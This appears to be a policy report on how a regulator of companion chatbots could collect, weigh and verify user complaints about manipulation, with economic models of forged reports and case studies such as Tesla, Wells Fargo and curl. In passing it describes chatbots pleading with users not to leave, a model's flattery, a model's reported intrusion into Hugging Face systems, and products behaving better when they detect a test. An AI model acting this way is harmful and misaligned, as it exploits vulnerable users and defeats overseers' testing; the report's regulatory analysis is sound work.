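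The regulator could also check the two sets of reports against each other. If K's users send the regulator many complaints while K's company declares almost none, somebody should look at the company's support queue. Bommasani and colleagues warn that underreporting is common even where reporting is compulsory, and that such systems work best for problems that both sides want to fix. A company that earns money from pleading chatbots has little reason to report the pleading, so the regulator should ask for counts it can audit rather than rely on the company's judgement of what was manipulative.

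One proposal would let a developer satisfy some reporting requirements by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This would work poorly for manipulation because the tests can miss it. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update, for example, missed the model's flattery.

### A recommended intake

The following design suits a regulator of companion chatbots. It accepts nearly everything and uses proof to decide how much weight each report gets.

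1. Take reports from users, relatives, charities and lawyers, and ask which of these the person is. Charge no fee, and don't require the complainant to contact the company first.
2. Require six answers: the product, how the person reached it (app or website), the approximate date, what the chatbot did, what happened as a result, and the reporter's relationship to the user. Allow "I don't know" for the date and the route. Staff can work out the model version from the date once they have the company's update history.
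3. Start with the story in the person's own words, as the FTC's redesigned form does, and ask for the other details afterwards.
4. Check a phone number, an email address or a digital identity, and offer a route by post or through an advice centre to people who have none of these. Keep the identity from the company unless the person agrees to disclose it.
5. Invite a receipt and a short excerpt from the chat, but require neither. Warn people about illegal images before the upload page.
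6. Ask for one plain statement that the account is true as far as the person knows.

Staff then sort the reports into two groups. The first contains reports from people who passed an identity check, with repeat reports about the same victim merged, and the second contains all other reports, including anonymous ones. The regulator runs the sequential test once on the first group and once on all reports together. This makes ten tests across the five chatbots, which raises K's threshold at 1,000 reports from about 220 to about 223, a small increase that the extra information justifies. An alarm on the checked reports justifies an investigation. If only the combined count raises an alarm, staff should first find out why so many people failed or avoided the check, since either shame or forgery would produce that result.

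Staff should use receipts and transcripts to decide which cases to read first, but not whether a report counts towards the alarm, because companies can influence how easily their users obtain them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking for more documentation as the severity of an incident rises. This is sensible for companies but harsh on individuals, since the worst-affected users may be the least able to gather it. In serious cases, the regulator should offer a caseworker to help collect evidence.

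The regulator should also record how many people start the form and at which question they give up. Grosz and Raval used figures like these to find that the FTC's old form had been losing complaints. If a third of visitors leave at the phone check, and most of them had chosen "relative" as their role, the regulator knows to change the phone check for relatives.

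## Rewards, penalties and thresholds that discourage false reports

A competitor who forges complaints is making an investment, which pays off when

s × G > n × c + d × F.

Here s is the chance that the campaign succeeds, G the gain if it does, n the number of forged reports, c the cost of filing each one, d the chance of getting caught and F the penalty.

In the invented example, Chatbot K has 141 honest reports, and a competitor needs about 75 forged ones to push it over the alarm threshold. Suppose a false alarm is worth $200,000 to the competitor, the campaign always works and nobody gets caught. The competitor then loses money only if each forged report costs more than $200,000 ÷ 75, or about $2,670.

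Phone checks fall far short of this. In 2025, University of Cambridge researchers published prices from the online market for fake accounts. Passing a text-message check cost $0.26 on average with a US number and $4.93 with a Japanese one, so passing 75 checks with US numbers would cost about $20. A real, long-used account costs more. If K charged $10 a month and the regulator counted only people who had subscribed for three months, 75 accounts would cost $2,250, or $30 each.

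A fee of $2,670 would also deter every honest victim. The victim pays it only once but gains almost nothing by complaining, while the competitor expects $200,000. Raising a flat fee therefore deters victims long before it deters a determined forger.

Raising the threshold doesn't help much either. If the regulator raised the factor in its test from 1.5 to 2, the competitor would need 139 forged reports instead of 75, and the break-even cost would still be about $1,440 per report. Meanwhile K's 240 reports, if they were all genuine, would no longer set off the alarm.

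It is more effective to make a forged alarm less useful. If the regulator investigates privately before it announces anything, most forged alarms will come to nothing:

| Chance that a forged alarm brings the competitor its $200,000 | Cost per report needed to deter the competitor |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,667 |
| 50% | $1,333 |
| 10% | $267 |
| 1% | $27 |

### Retaliation against people who report

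Honest people also consider the downsides of reporting, and for some the biggest is possible retaliation by the accused. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game between a regulator, a person who may be misbehaving and a witness whose messages nobody can verify. The accused can threaten to punish the witness if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes whenever the witness reports something and never otherwise, the accused can tell from an intervention that the witness talked.

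Suppose one engineer at K's company knows that it tests ways to keep lonely users from leaving, and the engineer would lose $50,000 if fired. If inspectors come only after a report, the company can infer from an inspection that the engineer reported it, so reporting is certain to cost the engineer $50,000. Threatening to fire the engineer costs the company nothing if the engineer stays silent, because the company never has to carry out the threat.

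Now suppose inspectors visit 20% of companies each year at random and 70% of those they have a report about. Reporting then raises the engineer's risk of being fired by 50 percentage points, so the expected cost of reporting falls to $25,000. In one year out of five, a company that carries out its threat must also fire an engineer who did not report. In exchange for this protection, the regulator leaves 30% of reports without an inspection and inspects some innocent companies.

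The argument assumes that the accused knows who could have reported, which is true of employees but much less so of users. K has a million users, so an investigation that follows 240 reports gives the company little idea who complained unless the regulator forwards the names. If a user's name does get out, the company can retaliate by closing the account and taking the companion away.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research, the researchers surveyed 2,245 workers about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors. Some workers simply answered the questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did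 not prove that the worker had made one.

Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and reports of threats by 45% from 9.9%. The percentage increase was smallest for threats, which workers were already more willing to report.

Analysts can still recover the true share from such data. Suppose the software turns 20% of denials into complaints, and 247 of 1,000 answers end up as complaints. The true share t then satisfies t + 0.2 × (1 − t) = 0.247, so t is about 5.9%.

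Deniability protects workers who lie out of a grudge as well as those who are afraid to report, so some of the additional reports could be false. The method also belongs in a survey rather than a complaint database, where random complaints would ruin the count of real ones. The regulator of the five chatbots needs a survey anyway to estimate how many harmed users stay silent, so it could add this protection cheaply. The regulator would pick the respondents at random, so forgers couldn't volunteer.

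### When accusations support one another

A regulator may hope that several complaints provide more evidence together than the sum of what each provides alone. Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, worked out when that is true for accusations of sexual misconduct, which often leaves no physical evidence.

In this model, a guilty person harms somebody in each of two periods with probability p. An innocent person meets a potential false accuser in each period with probability q. Victims and false accusers face the same costs and both want an arrest, which requires two accusations. The only difference is that p is larger than q, because sexual offenders tend to repeat their crimes while grudges against an innocent person are more haphazard. A victim therefore has more reason to expect that someone else will also accuse the person, and is more willing to speak first.

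In the numerical example, p is 30% and q is 10%. If nobody has spoken before, about 22% of victims speak at once, but only 8% of false accusers do. The table shows how much the accusations count. The last column, added for this report, assumes that 10% of people in the position of the accused are guilty.

| Accusations | How many times likelier if the accused is guilty | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
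| One, made promptly | 7.2 | 44% |
| Two, if everybody always reported at once | 9 | 50% |
| Two, one of them delayed | 20.5 | 69% |
| Two, both prompt | 24.8 | 73% |

If a single accusation is enough for an arrest, the advantage disappears. Victims are then less likely than false accusers to report immediately, because they have more reason to think that another victim exists who could report instead. A regulator that withdrew a product after one complaint would therefore attract false reports, which is roughly what happened when Ye and Steinhardt let their simulated agents eliminate a rival with a single report.

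Lee and Suen's result depends on false accusers acting separately. A competitor with 75 accounts knows that more accusations will follow its first, because it will write them itself. The reports about K support one another only to the extent that they come from different people who didn't coordinate.

The discount for late accusations doesn't apply to chatbots either. Late accusations are discounted because false accusers more often wait until someone else has taken the risk. But people who recover from a delusion complain late because they didn't know earlier that anything was wrong.

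### When the accused plans around the threshold

Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by letting the accused choose how many offences to commit. They start with a legal puzzle in which a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two independent charges, and the court requires 90% to convict. The court acquits on both charges, although the defendant is 96% likely to have committed at least one offence. Some legal scholars have proposed convicting on the combined probability.

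Pei and Strulovici show that this can backfire when the penalty is severe and the only evidence is what witnesses report:

1. The judge ends up convicting only when both potential witnesses accuse. If one accusation were sometimes enough, two would always be, and the severe penalty would deter everyone. The judge would then have no reason to believe any accusation.
2. An offender who knows this commits at most one offence, since a lone accuser cannot secure a conviction.
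3. The victim of that offence infers that the other potential witness probably saw nothing. Accusing alone is likely to fail and bring retaliation, so the victim is less willing to speak.
4. Someone who saw no offence thinks it likelier that the other person did, and is more willing to join in with a false accusation.

Accusations then carry little information, and offences are frequent despite the severe penalty. The judge convicts only if all the witnesses accuse, and their combined reports become less informative as the number of witnesses grows. In a later version of the paper, Pei and Strulovici (2021) find that judging by the combined probability lowers the maximum number of crimes but raises their expected frequency.

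If a regulator bans a chatbot only when both older users and teenagers complain, the company can exploit one group without risking a ban. A harmed older user who suspects that teenagers are treated decently then has little reason to complain.

Pei and Strulovici prefer to judge each charge separately, so that the chance of conviction rises in proportion to the number of accusations and every offence adds to the risk of conviction. The regulator in the example would act on harm to either group alone. Where separate judgements are impractical, a milder penalty can work better than a severe one, because a single accusation then sometimes leads to a conviction. Fewer people offend under the milder penalty, but those who do may commit several offences.

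The argument is weaker for companion chatbots, for two reasons. If a chatbot pleads with all its users, each victim can expect others to have seen the same thing. And the alarm about K leads only to an investigation, after which any fine should rest on the regulator's own evidence. The model is still a strong argument against automatic penalties triggered by a complaint count.

It also suggests adding a milder response below the alarm threshold. If nothing happens below 220 reports in 1,000, K's company has no reason to worry about its first 219. The regulator could run the same test with a factor of 1.2, which gives a threshold of about 190, and privately send the company written questions above that count. A competitor would need fewer false reports to trigger the questions than to trigger an investigation, but would gain little from them.

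### Information escrows

The law professor Ian Ayres and his co-author Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows to spare people from having to speak first. An escrow keeps a complaint sealed until a set number of other people complain about the same person. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that eight US universities had adopted by late 2017, lets a student choose to have a report released to the university only if another student names the same perpetrator.

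The escrow brings in more victims, but also more false accusers. Lee and Suen point out that filing a sealed report has almost no downside, so both groups file at once and the victims' greater willingness to go first no longer distinguishes them. In their numerical example, two matched reports are only 9 times as likely if the accused is guilty as if the accused is innocent, compared with about 25 times for two prompt reports made openly.

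By their formulas, two accusations emerge against about 3.5% of guilty people and 0.15% of innocent ones under open reporting. The escrow raises these figures to 9% and 1%, exposing about two and a half times as many guilty people and more than six times as many innocent ones.

The escrow can even fail completely. Suppose a university acts only when it is at least 60% sure, and 10% of people in the accused's position are guilty. Two open reports meet that standard, but two matched reports make the university only 50% sure. Students who understand this have no reason to file in the escrow. Keith Hiatt, then at the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school, raised a different concern, that Callisto could entrench the attitude that women need corroboration before anyone believes them.

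An escrow that released complaints about K after one match would be pointless, because a product with a million users will always get a match, and one person with two phone numbers can create one. A one-match rule would be more useful for employees, since few people at a company know what it tests. A regulator could let an insider seal a report until a colleague files one about the same practice.

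For frightened users, the regulator could instead count each report immediately but keep the story sealed until the user agrees to let an investigator read it. Users would control who learns about their romance with a chatbot, and their reports would still appear in the statistics. Staff couldn't check sealed reports for text shared with other reports, so they would have to count them the same way as anonymous ones.

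### Letting the company admit a failure

A company usually knows more than the regulator about whether a complaint is true. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, designed a procedure that uses this knowledge, for services that the same customers buy repeatedly:

1. The company may admit that the service was bad and refund the customer. The system then records no complaint.
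2. If the company claims that the service was good, the customer can dispute this.
3. A dispute means that one side is lying. The system can't tell which, so the customer pays a small fine and the company's reputation suffers.

Their example is pizza delivery. A delivered pizza costs 1, a pizza at a local restaurant costs 1.2, and a hot pizza is worth 2 to the customer. The restaurant's pizza is always hot, so its net benefit is always 0.8. A hot delivery gives a net benefit of 1, and a cold one a loss of 1. If a share x of deliveries arrive cold, the average net benefit is 1 − 2x. The customer keeps ordering only if this is at least 0.8, so x can't exceed 10%.

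That is also the limit on false reports in the system. All of them come from customers who got a cold pizza but reported no problem, because complaining incurs a fine and the company might refuse their next order. Customers can lower the limit by complaining persistently until the company expects it. When the company believes that more than 40% of customers always tell the truth, the limit falls to 0.5%.

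The result is less reassuring for companion chatbots. If K's users are so attached that the best alternative is worth only 0.2 to them, the same calculation gives x ≤ 40%. Users will put up with more mistreatment without complaining when a product makes them more dependent on it.

Jurca and Faltings also considered customers who want to hurt the company. In the simplest case, a customer's first false complaint exposes them, and the company can then prevent further recorded complaints by refunding that customer every time. A saboteur who poses as an honest but careless customer can falsely complain about more orders, up to about 7.6% with the numbers in the pizza example.

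This protection assumes that changing identity is difficult. The system records one false complaint per saboteur, but a competitor with 75 phone numbers can pose as 75 people and have 75 complaints recorded, the number it needs against K.

The fine for a disputed complaint is a bad idea for a chatbot regulator. A poor user might not risk complaining, and a frightened user would take the fine as confirmation that complaining is dangerous. Someone who blames a chatbot for ordinary insomnia would be fined for an honest mistake. The regulator should still let the company admit a failure and refund the user, but the complaint must stay in the statistical count. Otherwise, K's company could switch off a genuine alarm by refunding 25 of its 240 complainants $10 each, a total of $250.

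Individual relief and statistics therefore need separate procedures. The regulator counts a report when it arrives and keeps it in the count even if the company later pays a refund. Anyone who wants a refund asks for one on a separate page, with a receipt, and the company learns their name only at that point.

The separation also makes filing less attractive to complaint mills. Credit repair firms send the CFPB large numbers of complaints because a complaint can get a bad entry deleted from a credit report. They would gain nothing from a complaint that only adds to a count, though law firms that want a high count would still have a reason to file.

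### Rewards

Paying for useful reports might encourage people to come forward. The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for reports of real security vulnerabilities in 2019. By the time it stopped, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 reports.

The share of reports that turned out to be real fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many of the rest were fluent AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist. Each report occupied several members of a seven-person security team, often for half an hour or more apiece. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for poor reports.

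The calculation a saboteur would make also explains the flood of reports to curl. A confirmed flaw paid more than $1,100 on average, so a report with even a 5% chance of being confirmed was worth about $57, and asking a chatbot to write one costs next to nothing. The people who sent these reports had no wish to damage curl, and many may have believed what the chatbot wrote.

The closure is only moderately good evidence about the effect of removing a reward. Stenberg later described much less junk but a heavy load of reports, many of them good, and AI tools had improved a great deal in the same months. The closure is better evidence about what a reward attracts once reports take little effort to write.

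Paying for complaints about manipulation would be worse than paying for reports of software flaws. A curl developer can run the code and see whether the flaw is there, but staff reviewing a complaint often can't tell whether a chatbot's pleading caused someone's bad decision. A reward would also tempt poor people to exaggerate, and it would let the company's lawyers argue that honest complainants were motivated by money.

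Rewards make more sense for insiders, whose documents investigators can check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It pays only after a successful case, so a false report earns nothing.

Charities and other organisations that report regularly could earn credit for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people score best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Suppose a charity gives a probability that an investigation will confirm manipulation by K, and receives 1 point minus the square of its error. If it believes the probability is 80% and says so, it gets 0.96 points when the investigation confirms the problem and 0.36 when it doesn't, an average of 0.84. Saying 100% would earn an average of 0.80.

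*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) applies such a rule to banks that share warnings about money laundering. Banks have reasons to understate what they know, since a warning can trigger a costly investigation or reveal something to a rival. In the paper's simulations on synthetic data, compulsory sharing without the scoring rule achieved 56% of the best possible outcome, barely better than the 54% with no sharing. With the rule, the figure was 87%.

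For a chatbot regulator, this matters mainly for the complaint counts that companies would have to submit, since K's company gains by keeping its own count low. Scores can't fully prevent misreporting. They require a verified outcome, which may take years, and a rival who expects to gain $200,000 from a false alarm won't care about losing a fraction of a point.

### Deposits

A deposit that people get back unless staff find the complaint false looks fairer than a fee, but it has to be large to deter a serious forger. Even $20 is a lot for someone whose companion app has already emptied their bank account, and a person who is unsure whether the chatbot manipulated them will worry about losing the deposit.

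Deposits are easier to justify when paid representatives file the complaints. Since April 2025, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims firms and other professional representatives £250 for each complaint beyond their first ten in a year, and credits back £175 if the customer wins. People who complain for themselves, or through a relative or a charity, pay nothing.

A chatbot regulator could adopt this charge for refund claims. Using it for the complaint count would be risky, because a complaint mill could avoid the charge by filing in its clients' names, and staff would no longer know that a firm was involved.

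### Suspending people who misuse the channel

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, the processing of notices and complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must judge each case individually, considering how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. They must also publish the number of such suspensions.

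The share of a reporter's complaints that are unfounded matters because a busy charity will make more mistakes than an occasional troublemaker. A charity that sends 200 reports, 10 of them unfounded, has a better record than someone who sends 10 reports, 9 of them unfounded.

The phrase "manifestly unfounded" protects people who make honest mistakes. According to the Act's recitals, it covers only notices that a layperson can see are baseless without any substantive analysis. The VAERS report about turning into the Incredible Hulk would qualify, but a sincere, mistaken report that a companion chatbot caused someone's depression would not. Most competent forgeries would also fall outside the definition, because they aren't obviously false.

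A suspension also works only if the complainant keeps the same identity. A competitor who files one complaint from each of 75 numbers would not appear to file frequently, so Article 23, which is aimed at mills and obsessive individuals, would not apply to the campaign.

When someone repeatedly sends unfounded reports, a chatbot regulator should keep accepting their reports but suspend the weight it gives them. It could move that person's reports into the group of unchecked reports for six months, after a warning and with a way to appeal. Someone who has sent nine unfounded complaints may still have a real one, and people in the middle of a delusion may be among the most frequent and least coherent complainants.

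### Penalties for deliberate lies

Fines provide the remaining deterrence needed against a serious competitor, because honest people don't have to pay them. If the regulator checks alarms privately, and a forged alarm therefore has a 10% chance of bringing the competitor its $200,000, the expected gain is $20,000. If phone numbers cost about $20 in total and investigators catch one campaign in ten, a fine of about $200,000 removes the profit. Also requiring three-month subscriptions would reduce the necessary fine only to $177,500, and complaints from victims on the free version would no longer count.

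The fine deters only someone who can pay it. A start-up with one chatbot and little money has much to gain from sabotage and may go bankrupt if caught, so the regulator would also need the power to penalise the managers who ordered the campaign.

The penalty must require proof that the person knew the report was false. The form should say so in one sentence next to the signature, and add that nobody will be penalized for a mistake.

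## Checking an alarm before acting on it

An alarm is often wrong even when nobody has cheated. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 AI products, 10 of which manipulate their users. Its alarm catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others because of bad luck, publicity or forged complaints. On average it flags 8 manipulative products and 49.5 others, so only about 14% of the flagged products are manipulative. The percentage is this low, even though the alarm is fairly good, because products that don't manipulate their users outnumber those that do by 99 to 1.

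A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the alarm's mistakes. It helps very little if it tends to go wrong on the same products:

| Stage | Manipulative products still flagged | Other products still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Plus an independent check that is equally accurate | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Plus a check that wrongly confirms 60% of the false alarms | 6.4 | 29.7 | 18% |

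The last row shows the result a regulator could get by phoning complainants after a scary news story. The complainants would sincerely repeat what they wrote, and staff would count the same error twice.

The second check also misses 1.6 of the 8 manipulative products that the alarm caught, so a product that passes one check should stay on a watch list.

These figures depend heavily on how common manipulation is. If 200 of the 1,000 products were manipulative, the alarm alone would be right 80% of the time. A regulator of companion chatbots is probably closer to that situation, since De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells on five of the six apps they audited. The harder question for that regulator is whether Chatbot K is worse than its rivals and whether it does serious harm.

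### Five checks, in order

It makes sense to start with checks that need few resources and that the company won't notice, and to approach the company once there is something specific to ask about.

The first step is to contact a random sample of complainants. Dai and colleagues list verifying a subset of reports as one way to learn how people report. The sample has to be random because calling only the people with the most vivid stories would tell staff little about the other complaints. In the invented example, the alarm about K holds if at least 76 of the 100 identical letters came from separate people with their own complaints. Staff pick ten of the letters at random and ask each sender when they used K, what happened and where the letter came from. If only 75 of the 100 letters were genuine, the chance that all ten would turn out to be genuine is less than 5%. Ten phone calls could therefore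 nearly settle which of the regulator's two counts to believe.

Some of the ten won't answer. Their accounts may be forged, or they may be ashamed, so staff should record a missing answer as unknown and draw another name. A determined competitor can also hire people to answer calls. At best, the calls prove that real people had a bad experience while using K. They don't prove that K caused it, just as complaints from real parents didn't prove that Pampers caused their babies' rashes.

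Next, staff should try to reproduce the behaviour with test accounts, which no complainant controls. One conversation proves little because chatbots give different answers to the same message. If K threatens departing users in 5% of conversations, staff need 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need several personas, for example a recent widower who wants to cancel, a teenager, an insomniac and a confident user who is bored. In simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues, models manipulated only the 2% of users who were susceptible. If K does the same, a thousand conversations with the bored user could miss it.

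Four personas with 60 conversations each make 240 conversations for K. Staff should keep the full transcripts, note the dates in case the company updates the model, and avoid steering the chatbot toward manipulative replies.

Evidence from test accounts can be persuasive in court. State investigators in New Mexico posed as children in accounts they opened on Meta's platforms, and the state sued under its consumer protection law. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

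A delusion that takes weeks to build up is hard to reproduce with test accounts, and deliberately inducing one in a volunteer would be unethical. A company can also program its product to behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests of its diesel cars, so testers should use ordinary phones and paid subscriptions. Their results prove that K can behave this way, but provide little evidence of how often real users encounter it.

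The third check is to run the same conversations on K's four rivals, which brings the total to 1,200 conversations. The people who classify the replies should not know which chatbot wrote them. If all five chatbots plead equally often, K's extra complaints probably come from users who are more willing to complain, and the regulator has found a problem with the whole market.

Small differences between products in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues could easily be due to chance. The rates for Replika and Character.ai were 31% and 26.5%, but with 200 conversations on each, two identical apps would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The 45-point gap between PolyBuzz and Chai is far too large to be due to chance.

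The regulator should then demand records from the company, starting with an order to preserve them. A regulator can ask a company to keep its records long before it can prove anything. For example, in a letter to OpenAI of 4 August 2026, state attorneys general (2026) asked the company to keep all documents about an intrusion by one of its AI models into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They based the request on facts that were already public.

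The most valuable records are those of the company's own experiments. If K's company randomly gave some users a pleading farewell and others a neutral one, its logs show how much longer the first group stayed. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be equally lonely to begin with, so loneliness wouldn't explain the difference. Internal complaints show what the company knew and when. As part of an investigation by a coalition of states, New York subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, on minors and older people, and on internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. However, the company chooses what to hand over unless the regulator has the power to inspect its systems and penalise omissions.

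Finally, the regulator should look for evidence that neither the complainants nor the company controls. For K, this could be a survey of users whom the regulator picks at random from all five products, payment records from app stores, or hospital records if the complaints describe breakdowns. Such evidence is slow to obtain and often doesn't exist for the harm in question, but it can settle a case when it does.

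### The Tesla petition

In December 2019, Brian Sparks, the investor who had bet against Tesla's shares, petitioned NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, for a recall of Tesla's cars over sudden unintended acceleration.

The petition relied mainly on other people's complaints. At first it cited 127 from NHTSA's own files, which described 110 crashes and 52 injuries. Sparks kept adding to it, and the *Sixth Addendum to Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2020), from September, reported ten more complaints. In an Associated Press interview printed in the Daily Herald, Sparks called Tesla's rate of such complaints "absurdly high", which is essentially an argument that Tesla was over-represented in them. Sparks also submitted a theory about how an electronic fault could cause the acceleration.

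NHTSA reviewed the complaints along with information from Sparks and Tesla, including pre-crash data from the cars that showed which pedal the driver had pressed. The agency concluded in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in every case with usable data. It found no fault in the pedals, motor controls or brakes that had contributed to any of the crashes, and it rejected the electronic theory for relying on wrong assumptions about the cars' design and logs. In January 2021 it therefore refused to open a defect investigation. The petition by then covered 662,000 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*.

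The crashes were real, and most of the drivers presumably believed what they wrote. They were wrong about the cause, and interviewing a hundred of them would not have revealed it. Sparks had bet against Tesla, though he accepted the result. His bet was a good reason to be suspicious but not to refuse the petition, because it was not evidence about the pedals.

The car data were not fully independent, because Tesla designed the recording systems and supplied some of the information. Even if drivers pressed the wrong pedal, the car could still be to blame. In a later petition, Costas Lakafossis argued that Tesla's controls make this mistake more likely than petrol cars' controls do. NHTSA refused that petition too. Another petition, from 2023, asked NHTSA to reconsider its 2021 decision because of a theory about the cars' 12-volt electrical supply.

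Lakafossis's argument matters more for chatbots than for cars, because manipulation works by getting people to make a choice themselves. K's logs might show that every user who stayed had typed "All right, I'll stay", and K's company would call this the user's own choice. Besides these logs, the regulator would need a comparison group to see whether users who got a neutral farewell stayed as often.

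### The Wells Fargo warning

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checked complaints that turned out to have an innocent explanation, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large US banks, accepted an innocent explanation without checking it.

Wells Fargo set its staff a goal of selling eight products to each household. Employees who could not meet their targets opened accounts customers had not asked for. In January 2010, OCC examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division where this happened, about 700 whistleblower complaints that workers were gaming the incentive scheme. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), Tolstedt replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated.

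In the terms used for K, Tolstedt was claiming that Wells Fargo's staff filed more reports per problem than other banks' staff. That was possible, and the examiners could have tested it by comparing the number of these complaints with the number about other subjects or with the numbers at other banks. They could also have picked 30 of the 700 complaints at random, traced the accounts involved and asked the customers whether they had wanted them. This is much easier for bank examiners, who have access to the bank's records, than it would be for a regulator of chatbots.

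The OCC's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* (2017) reports that examiners attributed the complaints to the sales incentives. In September 2010 they also wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal, but they took no appropriate action. A 2011 review of the bank's complaint handling neither tested any complaints nor looked for their root causes. Another review that began in 2011 was supposed to look for patterns in complaints, but the OCC did not issue the resulting letter until January 2014.

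In September 2016, Wells Fargo paid a $185 million fine over practices that had led to as many as 2 million phony accounts, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. The Treasury inspector general's 2021 audit, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales*, reports that the bank's internal complaint data included employees' allegations of possible crimes.

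The examiners had the right suspicion six years before the fine, so a better alarm would not have helped them, but a rule about closing alarms might have. Staff who want to close an alarm should have to write down the innocent explanation, the check that supports it and the evidence that would make them reopen the case. Under this rule, the examiners could not have closed the alarm just because the company said its culture encourages complaints.

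### Whether complaint patterns lead to enforcement

The regulators in these two cases at least looked at the complaints. It is less clear how often a pattern in a public complaint database starts a case. Dai and colleagues knew of no case that started this way from the CFPB's database, although the CFPB has long publicly said that complaints help it supervise companies and enforce the law. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026), a statement by consumer groups, calls the database "a critical early warning system" for state attorneys general but names no case that began this way.

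Both sides could be right. Enforcement agencies rarely publish what first drew their attention to a company, so an outsider would miss many cases that began with complaints. Complaints can also help an agency choose among targets or find witnesses, even when they didn't prompt the investigation. Raval's nine fraud cases don't show that the complaints came first, because Raval left out cases with few complaints.

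By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing its use while researchers compared sick babies with healthy ones. The comparison confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners complained in nine months that their cars braked for no reason.

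Both agencies acted on fairly few reports, and their first actions were reversible. The CDC could have resumed vaccination if the comparison had shown no problem. During its tests, a chatbot regulator could similarly ask K's company to switch off the pleading replies, which would do the company little harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

People can also gather complaints with a particular action in mind. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers to find out whether companies underpay them. Its statistics helped drivers to organise and led to legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, gathered videos that YouTube users regretted watching and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately to blame. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Mozilla had no legal power over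 YouTube, which probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The largest enforcement effort against a chatbot company so far seems to have relied very little on public complaint databases. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed with a suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI disputes the allegations in all of these suits. By early December 2026 none had gone to trial, and no court had decided whether the allegations are true.

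The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Arizona's counts come closest to alleging manipulation. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), one alleges that OpenAI hid design choices, such as flattery and human-like behaviour, that make users dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing what they tell it with their parents, friends or the authorities, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

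Zweifel-Keegan describes the shared evidence as limited, and gives chat logs and whistleblower accounts as examples. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition also cites lawsuits by parents who blame ChatGPT for their children's deaths. According to PPC Land, Florida had used a published analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, a broadcasters' study of chatbot accuracy, and OpenAI's own statement about sycophancy. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states also quote OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion in the October suits.

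None of these accounts mentions a pattern in complaints to a public agency, although the FTC had released some such complaints a year earlier. In one, which appears in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a user writes that ChatGPT sent threats with images of a noose and an electric chair and produced a forged promissory note. The complaint doesn't show what the user had typed first. The parents' lawsuits are also complaints in a sense, but they come with transcripts, named witnesses and lawyers who are accountable for what they file. Letters to the attorneys general's offices could still have prompted some of the suits without appearing in them.

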